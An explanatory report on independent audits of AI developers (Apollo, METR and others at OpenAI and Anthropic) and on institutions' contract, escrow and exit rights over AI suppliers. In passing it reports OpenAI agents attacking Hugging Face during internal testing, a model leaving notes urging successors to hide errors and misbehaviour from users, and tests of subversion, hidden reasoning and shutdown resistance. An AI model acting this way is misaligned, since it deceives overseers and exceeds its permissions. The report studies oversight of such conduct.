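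The size of the most capable models is a harder problem. They run on many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to run large models entirely inside enclaves, because enclaves have limited memory and slow the models down. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, would let a company prove it had run a particular model without revealing the model, but the paper rejects them as too slow for commercial use. For now, a company that wants outsiders to examine the internals of its largest models will probably have to let them work on its own machines.

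## Who sets the terms of an independent audit

An auditor who works on a company's own machines needs the company's permission, and the company can attach conditions. It can choose the auditor, limit her questions, decide which employees she may talk to and remove passages from her report. In financial audits, law and professional standards settle many of these matters. In 2026, AI companies in the United States mostly negotiated them with auditors, which can be much smaller than the companies they audit. CNBC reports that METR, one such auditor, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading AI companies employ thousands.

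That September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give outsiders more access than they usually had before, but less than Altman promised.

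### What OpenAI agreed to

AI companies used to call in outside reviewers when a model was almost ready for release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. The new agreements also cover training and internal use. This is an improvement because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

Six Apollo researchers will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. They have a specific reason to look, because GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that advised future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted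 it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters most, because good results on the other tests and in internal use are weak evidence if a model can hide its reasoning.

For this work, OpenAI will let Apollo query selected models, including unreleased ones and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Apollo can also read relevant code, training data, monitoring records and transcripts of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It will publish two reports.

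METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records from the run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline that METR will test the company's monitors again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's post-training alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

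Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and although Goodfire will publish some findings, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz rightly thinks this looks much like contract work. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI's researchers are not a forum, because they have no power to judge the company or impose consequences on it. Goodfire may find more faults than any of the others, and OpenAI can fix them, but the public has no particular way to know what was found or fixed.

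METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Neither ITPro nor NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports what OpenAI pays the other three, if anything.

### Choosing the auditor and the questions

OpenAI picked all four assessors. Mowshowitz considers them good choices, and nothing suggests that OpenAI sought lenient ones. But readers can't tell which candidates a company avoided, and a company that picks its own auditors can switch to more lenient ones the next year.

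OpenAI can also agree to or refuse the questions. Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, for particular models and periods. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access". METR has more freedom because it sets its own priorities within the training run and can change its searches as it learns more.

Narrow questions are practical because six people can't, in four months, examine everything OpenAI does. A report on four precise claims is also easier to interpret than a general verdict that a company is safe. But the worst problem may lie just outside the agreed scope. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess, so readers will at least know where to be careful.

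OpenAI can also withhold information within the agreed scope if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, because Apollo would need to see the withheld information to judge whether OpenAI's reason was genuine.

Apollo asked for more, because it thinks an independent evaluation requires the same access an employee has, including all the useful data, logs and documents, even those the developer would like to hide. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, has given an example of why. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, an evaluator who sees only the score can't tell whether the model generally accepts shutdown or was trained for that test. An evaluator who can read the training data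 may be able to.

A company that chooses the date of its audit can pick a month when little is happening. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to repeat at regular intervals instead of waiting for each product launch. The exercise covered AI companies as a whole, including their best internal models and how they used and monitored AI. The companies took part voluntarily, though, so any of them could skip the next round.

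### Whom the auditor may talk to

Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo with relevant confidential information, Apollo has to stop the conversation and go through OpenAI. OpenAI would therefore probably find out if an engineer took a concern to Apollo, and after the October dismissals, many engineers may decide not to.

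According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. Reading internal messages can help in the same way. In the Horizon case, some of the most revealing evidence about the Post Office was in internal papers and minutes whose writers had never expected a court to read them.

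OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and have a way to obtain statements about things they have learned informally. It also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The lack of standards is a fair excuse for some awkward clauses in a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI fell short of a promise it could interpret without one, since it knows what access its own employees have.

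Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz is more sympathetic, but he also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He hopes the first phase will lead to that pledge being fulfilled.

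### What the auditor may publish

In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that this is hard to resolve because the details a company most wants to protect can also be the ones that show how dangerous its model is. For example, a design change may be a valuable secret and also make the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

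The November terms are a compromise under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had no such right after their summer test of OpenAI's monitors.

A reader may still get a conclusion without the evidence for it. Apollo objected to this and argued that evaluators should be able to share their results with an appropriate outside audience even if the developer tries to stop them. That audience could be a regulator with a duty of confidentiality rather than the general public. The regulator could read the full report and check that the published conclusion follows from it, and most trade secrets would still be protected.

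OpenAI has stricter rules for what employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for three days during a training run. If the monitoring records show a gap, Apollo can report it. If the records are unclear, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limited the assessment, but readers might not learn that the missing information concerned a monitor.

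The rule has a sensible purpose, because the engineer could be wrong. But a newspaper in the same position would print the claim, say it was unconfirmed and add the company's response. Apollo could do the same if OpenAI allowed it, and readers could judge the claim for themselves.

### Who can end the arrangement

When Apollo's four months are over, OpenAI can decline to invite it back. OpenAI has said it plans further assessments, and dropping an assessor soon after a critical report would attract bad publicity, but bad publicity did not stop the Post Office from ending Second Sight's contract.

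When an American listed company dismisses its financial auditor, it must report the change publicly within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements between them. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company must file that too. An AI company could commit to the same disclosures in a contract, without waiting for a law.

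### What Anthropic agreed to

On 14 October, METR published proposals that developers should allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. The following table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

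| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Subject | Four agreed claims about subversion | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Access | What Apollo needs to test those claims | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Off limits | Whatever OpenAI withholds for feasibility, security or intellectual property | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
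| Staff | Only those OpenAI authorises | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Publication | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the published evidence | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Response to redactions | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | METR can publicly question whether they were justified |

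METR's terms are much closer to the September pledge. Because the forbidden categories are defined in advance, METR can object if Anthropic tries to remove something outside them. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom banking regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave, so the comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic.

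The table also compares Anthropic's most generous arrangement with one of OpenAI's. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and freedom after the review.

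In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, and METR published reviews of two sections of the next report in October and November. This is one case, and Anthropic had strong public reasons to keep METR on, but it is some evidence that an unfavourable report need not end an auditor's access.

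### When the audited company pays

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Suppose an audit earns a small firm $1 million a year, and an unfavourable report would lower the chance that the client renews the contract from 90% to 50%. The report would cost the firm $400,000 in expected income the following year. Nobody has to ask for a favourable report, and the auditors may not notice that they have started giving the client the benefit of the doubt.

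*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the best-known example of an auditor with a conflict of interest. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and ignored signs of fraud. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Andersen earned about $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also required independent directors, instead of managers, to hire the auditor, though the audited company still pays.

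The same arrangement exists in cloud computing. A company that wants to sell cloud services to the US government generally hires and pays an accredited firm to assess its security, and the news organisation ProPublica has reported on the conflict of interest this creates. Accreditation can exclude unskilled firms, but it does less to prevent a competent firm from being lenient with a client so that it will be hired again.

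Better evidence than these examples comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. They studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. It also relied on a measurement that someone could repeat, and there is no comparable measurement of whether an AI model is safe.

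Payment is only one way an evaluator can lose independence. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some evaluators may come from AI companies and still own shares in them that they usually can't sell for some time. An evaluator may also hope to work for the company later, or the company might want to buy the evaluator. According to The Information, as reported by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz reasonably takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but an assessor that knows its client might buy it has much to gain by pleasing that client.

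Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent, for example by not owning its shares or taking its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Yet it directly pays Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' alignment. Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. This resembles Arthur Andersen's position as Enron's auditor, so Faculty's findings would carry more weight if someone else paid for them or if METR checked a sample.

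### How else to pay for audits

METR relies on donations and refuses fees, which removes one source of pressure. In August it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But METR still needs companies to give it access, and an auditor funded by donations may not have enough people. The six employees at Anthropic are already more than a tenth of METR's staff.

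Anthropic says that in the long term, funding for audits should come from pooled or government sources. A pool could work much like the experiment in Gujarat. Every large AI developer would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing power, and an independent body would choose and pay the auditors. No company could then punish an auditor by withholding its fee, though the companies could still campaign together for a smaller levy or a friendlier board.

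Koivula and Tlaie describe an early version of pooling. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers and insure them. It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect German cars and many other products. The association had a reason to be strict because, as the insurer, it could lose money if it passed a bad boiler. This arrangement would be hard to copy for the most capable AI models. Insurers learned the odds of a boiler explosion from many past explosions, but few would promise to cover an AI catastrophe because none has happened yet.

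Direct government funding would avoid dependence on the industry, but it would make audits depend on budgets and politics. The US government also buys AI and has quarrelled with at least one supplier, so companies might reasonably doubt that its auditors were neutral.

Since June 2025, Fathom, a policy non-profit, has promoted "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Under licensing, an evaluator that was too lenient could lose its licence. But if companies choose and pay their evaluators, they can still look for the most lenient one, and the government would have to notice the leniency before it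 could act.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Journalists and academics often test publicly available models without being appointed as auditors or asking permission. But AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid trying to bypass a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon may lose her account or, at worst, be sued.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies give independent researchers a safe harbour. A company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting vulnerabilities, and would protect researchers from having their accounts suspended for the same work. Because a company might recognise good faith only in researchers it favours, the proposal suggested letting universities or other trusted outsiders decide who qualified, or letting researchers appeal.

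Companies reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. The reporting rules partly address this, since a criminal is unlikely to tell the company what he found and wait for a repair. A safe harbour is also easy for a company to offer, because it doesn't have to share any secrets. This secrecy is also the main weakness of a safe harbour, because an uninvited researcher gets only black-box access, usually to the finished product, so she could not have discovered what OpenAI's agents were doing in July. But she can choose her own questions and publish what she likes, which no embedded assessor at OpenAI can do.

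### What the law requires

| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | What it does about audits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026 | Lets the European Commission evaluate a model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Commits signatories to outside evaluation of models with serious risks, with exceptions |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; laws signed then ordinarily take effect on 1 January | Create a framework for IVOs and a state register of AI auditors |
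| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill, introduced in July 2026 | Would make use of IVOs |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Contains a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

Of these arrangements, the EU's AI Act gives outsiders the strongest right of access. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer therefore doesn't choose the experts or the questions. But the Commission doesn't have to use this power, so a model can go on sale without an outside audit. The Act also doesn't guarantee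 that the public will see the results of an evaluation.

The code of practice fills some of these gaps for companies that sign it. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable when there are so few evaluators, but a company also benefits from not finding one. Signatories also agree to give some outside researchers free access to their models after release and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. A company normally can't delay these researchers' findings for more than 30 working days. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, although the researchers have to apply and the company sets the criteria. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

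American rules do less so far. CNBC describes one of the two California laws as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for IVOs and the other as a registry. Neither description mentions requiring AI companies to undergo an audit or giving auditors the right to see anything in particular. Knowing who is qualified to audit is still useful, especially to a smaller institution that wants to hire an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

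Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped draft. Lehane said he had told one of the representatives that OpenAI supported the part on IVOs. Congress should expect the companies to care most about the details that decide how strict an IVO can be, though their enthusiasm doesn't make it a bad idea.

Licensing auditors also requires knowing what a competent audit looks like, and evaluators themselves are not sure. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as systems grow more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research adds that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. A government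 that licensed evaluators now might officially approve methods that don't work well. It could reduce this risk by licensing people for their independence and skill without prescribing their methods.

The White House Accord has the most prominent signatories and the least detail. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could satisfy this with a long investigation of its safety practices or, on a generous reading, with a short test of something narrower. Neither the accord nor the September pledges specified who would fund the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to. A company that broke the pledge would suffer some embarrassment, which matters because the president has praised it for policing itself, but no court could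 force it to admit an auditor.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can, however, make a company produce evidence in a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its four agreements. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was only one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

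California already had an unusual interest in OpenAI's safety decisions. When OpenAI restructured, attorneys general obtained safety and security commitments from it, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group argues that these commitments cover the kinds of decisions OpenAI made around the July attack, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume training, and that OpenAI's non-profit parent must answer for them. The group has long campaigned on this subject, so its reading is not neutral.

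If the case goes ahead, the state can ask for internal documents and question employees under oath. OpenAI can object to a request, but a judge decides the dispute. The state doesn't need OpenAI to authorise a witness, or an attestation before it can use the testimony. METR could not query the internal model behind most of the July attack, but a court could consider ordering OpenAI to let an expert examine it.

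The state can also ask about OpenAI's own conduct, which METR largely left out of its investigation. Engineers who would not risk talking to an assessor would have legal grounds to answer a lawyer's questions truthfully, though they might still worry about their careers.

Litigation is slow, so by the time a judge rules on what happened in July 2026, OpenAI will probably have replaced every model involved. The state's lawyers will need experts who understand the records, and some of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or for the small groups that depend on those companies for access. The public may not see much of the evidence, because a judge can seal trade secrets, as in the disputes over DNA software, and the two sides can settle before a trial.

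## Keeping inspection and repair possible without the supplier

Even if an auditor or a court establishes what is wrong with a system, the institution using it may be unable to fix the fault. In the benefits case, an outside expert could show that the former tenant's registration added 31 points to the claimant's score. If the supplier were slow, bankrupt or unwilling to change the model, the agency would keep making the same error despite knowing its cause.

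An institution can prepare to inspect and repair a system without its supplier while the two are still on good terms. It can put rights in the contract, arrange for someone else to hold a copy of the system, plan how it would leave the supplier, and practise working without the system. It also needs staff who can do these things.

### What a contract can secure

Contract terms are usually the cheapest way to prepare, if the institution asks for them before signing. The most useful terms for inspection give it the logs, exports it can read in other software, the right to run its own tests, and notice before the model changes.

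*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells US federal agencies to include several such terms. It applies to contracts they put out to bid from 30 September 2025 and to later renewals of older ones. These contracts must protect against lock-in, for example through portable data and models, or rights to the code and models that a vendor produces under the contract. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, so it would not have helped with Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

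The rules on testing are the strongest part of the memo. When an agency tests a system independently, it must use its own data, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the vendor. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. But the memo protects only an agency's right to disclose the vendor's test results internally, so a contract could comply with the memo and still stop the agency from showing those results to a tribunal.

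The memo is weaker on repair. It encourages, but doesn't oblige, agencies to require that a vendor return to the previous version if a new one performs badly.

The General Services Administration (GSA) has since written a standard contract clause for large language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause overrides the supplier's commercial terms, so an agency doesn't have to negotiate each right from a weak position. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government can run automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time. But the clause applies only where a language model is a material feature of what the government buys, so it probably wouldn't cover a statistical fraud score like the benefits agency's.

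The clause gives the government a way to read records without clearly owning them. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that a system that works through intermediate steps, such as searching for documents, must provide a summary of the steps it records, including through an audit trail that other software can read. It doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that the final version excludes metadata and logs from the outputs that count as government data. An agency that expects appeals should therefore regularly copy the audit trail to its own computers.

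The agency also needs to save its records before the contract ends. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the contractor must then permanently delete government data and custom developments, including the weights of models it fine-tuned for the agency, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects people's privacy, but it could also destroy evidence a claimant needs for an appeal the following year. The clause requires contractors to support exports in standard formats, so the agency can save the records if someone requests them.

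Owning fine-tuned weights may not help much either. The contractor keeps the underlying model, and the agency's modifications may be useless without it.

The clause requires 30 days' notice before a material change, such as replacing the model, and notice within seven days of a material change that significantly worsens its accuracy or safeguards. GSA weakened one important protection while drafting the clause. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a June draft that required 30 days' notice before a contractor discontinued a model, and a period in which the agency could use the old and new models side by side, which would have let it run the same cases through both and look for differences. In the final version, a contractor whose own supplier withdraws a model must tell the agency within five business days of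 learning of it, and need only make its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

These rights also depend on GSA keeping its policy. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations. It can rescind that deviation, and formal rulemaking has not yet followed. A contract also can't keep a model running if the supplier goes bankrupt or a government orders it to stop, as customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found in June.

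### Escrow

Escrow is meant for some of these cases. The supplier deposits code, models or documents with a third party, the escrow agent, who releases them to the customer on agreed conditions. With ordinary software, the deposit normally includes the source code and instructions for turning it into a working program. The usual conditions are that the supplier becomes insolvent or stops maintaining the product. The customer tells the agent that a condition has occurred, the supplier has some time to object, and the customer then receives the code with a licence to maintain it for its own use.

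The customer pays a fee, and more if it wants the agent to check that the deposit works. This check is worth having because a supplier may deposit an old version or forget a component, and the customer might not find out until the supplier's engineers have gone.

The usual release conditions don't help against a solvent supplier that refuses to admit a fault. The benefits agency could ask for another condition that would release the model if the supplier failed to correct a fault within 60 days of an independent expert confirming it. A supplier would resist this, since it could then lose control of its code over an ordinary disagreement. A narrower version would give the deposit only to the expert, who would correct the fault and return the deposit.

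Escrow can work well for a small model. The fraud score uses about 140 columns of data and would probably run on an ordinary laptop. A competent statistician who had the weights, the code that prepares the data and a description of each column could reproduce the claimant's score and test a correction.

A large language model is much harder to use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If each AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a customer needs at least 13 chips to hold the parameters, plus memory to process requests. To use the deposit, the customer also needs the software that spreads the work across those chips, the supplier's instructions to the model, any separate filters, and engineers who have run something similar.

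A customer who can run the model may still be unable to repair it. Retraining may require the original data and training code, which the supplier may have no right to deposit because some of it belongs to other companies. If the supplier rents its model from someone else, it has no weights to deposit. Letson and colleagues report that GSA's June draft exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, so an agency that wanted them would have had to bargain for them separately.

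An institution that wants to keep its own copy of a model may do better to choose an open-weight one from the start, which it can test on its own hardware before depending on it. GSA's clause distinguishes these models from "fully open" ones, whose developers also publish the code and training data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A customer with only the weights can adjust the model to repair a fault but can't examine the training data that produced it.

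### What exit plans require, and whether they work

A bank that receives a working copy of its supplier's system still has to move its customers and records. Since January 2025, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for this. It also covers their technology suppliers. A hosted AI model would generally count as a technology service under the regulation.

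Firms must plan an exit from services that support a critical or important function. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8*, they must consider what they would do if the supplier failed, if its service got worse, or if they had to end the contract on grounds listed in DORA. They must be able to leave without disrupting their business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming the service to clients. The text reproduced by Springlex (2022) also requires them to identify alternatives and test their plans sufficiently.

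DORA puts obligations on suppliers too, partly through the contracts that firms must sign with them. For critical functions, the contract must let the firm, an expert it appoints and its regulator inspect and audit the supplier. It must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period while the firm moves away. European authorities directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical, and can impose daily penalties on those that don't cooperate with an investigation. These rules are considerably stronger than GSA's clause, which leaves most of the enforcement to the customer.

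Whether firms could leave a supplier if they had to is much less clear. In the European Central Bank's 2023 data on large banks, as summarised in Allen & Overy's *Outsourcing on the rise*, half of outsourcing contracts concerned time-critical activities. The banks could not bring 20% of contracts back in-house, and could not move 5% to another provider. Arthur Cox's *A Practitioner’s Guide to IT Outsourcing* gives a far worse figure, with about 82% of critical or important arrangements difficult or impossible to move to another provider. Nearly all of those would also be hard to bring back in-house.

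The two sets of figures conflict less than they appear to, because "difficult or impossible" is a much broader category than "impossible" and Arthur Cox's figure covers only critical or important arrangements. Together they suggest that most firms could eventually leave a supplier but might struggle to do it quickly. Both are based on reports of how hard leaving would be, not on cases of firms that left in an emergency.

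In Finextra's *ECB warns banks on outsourcing risks*, the European Central Bank says more than 10% of banks' outsourcing contracts for critical functions broke the relevant rules, and 60% of those contracts had gone three years without an audit.

In the European Central Bank's 2024 exercise on recovery from a cyberattack, banks had to show that they could restore backed-up data and coordinate with critical suppliers, according to The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks’ strengths and gaps*. This is good practice for an outage, but because the suppliers were there to help, the exercise didn't test whether a bank could manage without them.

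### Working without the system

Leaving a supplier can take months, and people need decisions in the meantime. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee imagines a bank customer abroad checking a suspicious transaction when the bank's AI assistant stops because the model behind it is no longer available. The bank could switch to another company's model, offer a fixed menu that lets the customer block her card, or put her through to a person.

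The second model would preserve most of the service, but the bank would have to keep testing it while hardly using it. It might also fail at the same time as the first. Allen & Overy report that ten providers receive 30% of large banks' outsourcing budgets, so two AI suppliers could easily rent computers from the same cloud company. If thousands of customers switched at once, the second supplier could run out of capacity.

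The menu is cheap, and its designers can explain everything it does, but it handles only the problems they expected. People are more flexible but much slower, and they need a way to access the customer's records that doesn't depend on the failed system.

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to return to manual work in March 2019, after ransomware locked many of its computers. The BBC reported that the attack affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites, and that staff turned to pen and paper. Some production lines ran manually, and retired workers came back to help. A week after the attack, Hydro said that most of the business that shapes aluminium into parts was running at 70% to 80% of normal output. The division that made building systems was almost at a standstill, while energy production was normal. The BBC put the cost at £45 million.

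Hydro lost ordinary computers, not an AI model, and its workers could still see the metal they were working on, whereas a caseworker who loses her records may have nothing to work on. But the case shows that manual working can preserve a lot of output in one part of a company and very little in another. It also shows how much can depend on people who learned the work before the computers arrived, who may all be unable to come back in another 20 years.

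A drill can reveal this in advance. Suppose the benefits agency receives 6,000 claims a week, and a caseworker needs half an hour to assess one by hand. That is 3,000 hours of work a week, enough for about 86 people working 35 hours each. If the agency has only 30 caseworkers, they can assess 2,100 claims a week, and the backlog will grow by 3,900. The agency could decide beforehand to pay the smaller claims without checking them and recover any overpayments later. Some fraud would get through, but claimants would be less likely to lose their homes because of an outage.

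EU financial firms already have to test whether they can continue critical functions in an emergency, under rules set out in Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024). For an agency that makes decisions about people, a useful drill would measure accuracy as well as speed. Staff would assess a sample of real claims without seeing the model's scores, and someone would check their work. The drill would also give caseworkers regular practice, which may slow the loss of skill. But it takes time from current claims, so managers will be tempted to cancel it when the office is busy.

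### The staff who use these rights

All of these remedies require people. An agency with a contractual right to test its model needs someone to assemble the test cases, run them and notice strange results, though not necessarily the same person for each task. A statistician may see that the model flags an unusual number of claimants in one district, but a caseworker is more likely to know that the district has many short lets and out-of-date registrations.

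Vought requires agencies to set up a team with varied expertise when they buy AI, and suggests including people who know about procurement, technology, privacy, law, budgets and evaluation. He leaves room for others but doesn't mention the people who currently do the work the AI will take over. They are the most likely to recognise a bad decision, so an agency should add them.

Senior managers also need enough knowledge to take a warning seriously. A European Central Bank review, reported in Finextra's *ECB to focus attention on bank outsourcing, legacy tech*, found that institutions with technology specialists on their boards assessed themselves more cautiously. Careful institutions may be more likely to appoint specialists, so this doesn't prove that the specialists caused the caution.

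A small council can't employ a machine-learning engineer for a fault that occurs every few years. It could share one with 20 other councils, or pay a university to be on call. Shared staff know each system less well, though, and if the councils all bought the same model, they will all need the engineer in the same week. Each council should still have at least one employee who understands the council's data and knows whom to call.

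### Is independence worth the money?

A fully independent institution could run, inspect and retrain every system it uses without outside help. Few institutions could afford this, and those that tried might end up with worse systems. A supplier with a thousand customers can hire better engineers than any one of them could, and when one customer reports a fault, the supplier can fix it for all of them. The Post Office tried to build its own replacement for Horizon and gave up. Strict contract terms can also drive away good suppliers or raise their prices, which is one reason GSA softened its clause after industry complained.

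This objection is strong against making every institution fully independent, but much weaker against keeping enough control to notice an error, stop it and help the people affected. That much control usually costs far less than the ability to rebuild the model. An institution can decide how much more to buy by considering how much harm an uncorrected error would do and how long it would take to restore control.

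Let f be the number of serious faults expected per year, h the harm that a fault does each day, and T the number of days from the start of the fault until the institution has stopped the harm. The expected harm per year is:

f × h × T

Suppose a fault in the fraud score wrongly stops payments to 400 people, who lose £20 a day each, and the agency expects one such fault every two years. Then f is 0.5 and h is £8,000. The costs and times in this table are also invented.

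| Preparation | Yearly cost | Days to restore control | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agency waits for the supplier | £0 | 90 | £360,000 | £360,000 |
| Its own logs, a manual override and trained staff | £150,000 | 10 | £40,000 | £190,000 |
| The same, plus escrow and engineers to retrain the model | £550,000 | 7 | £28,000 | £578,000 |

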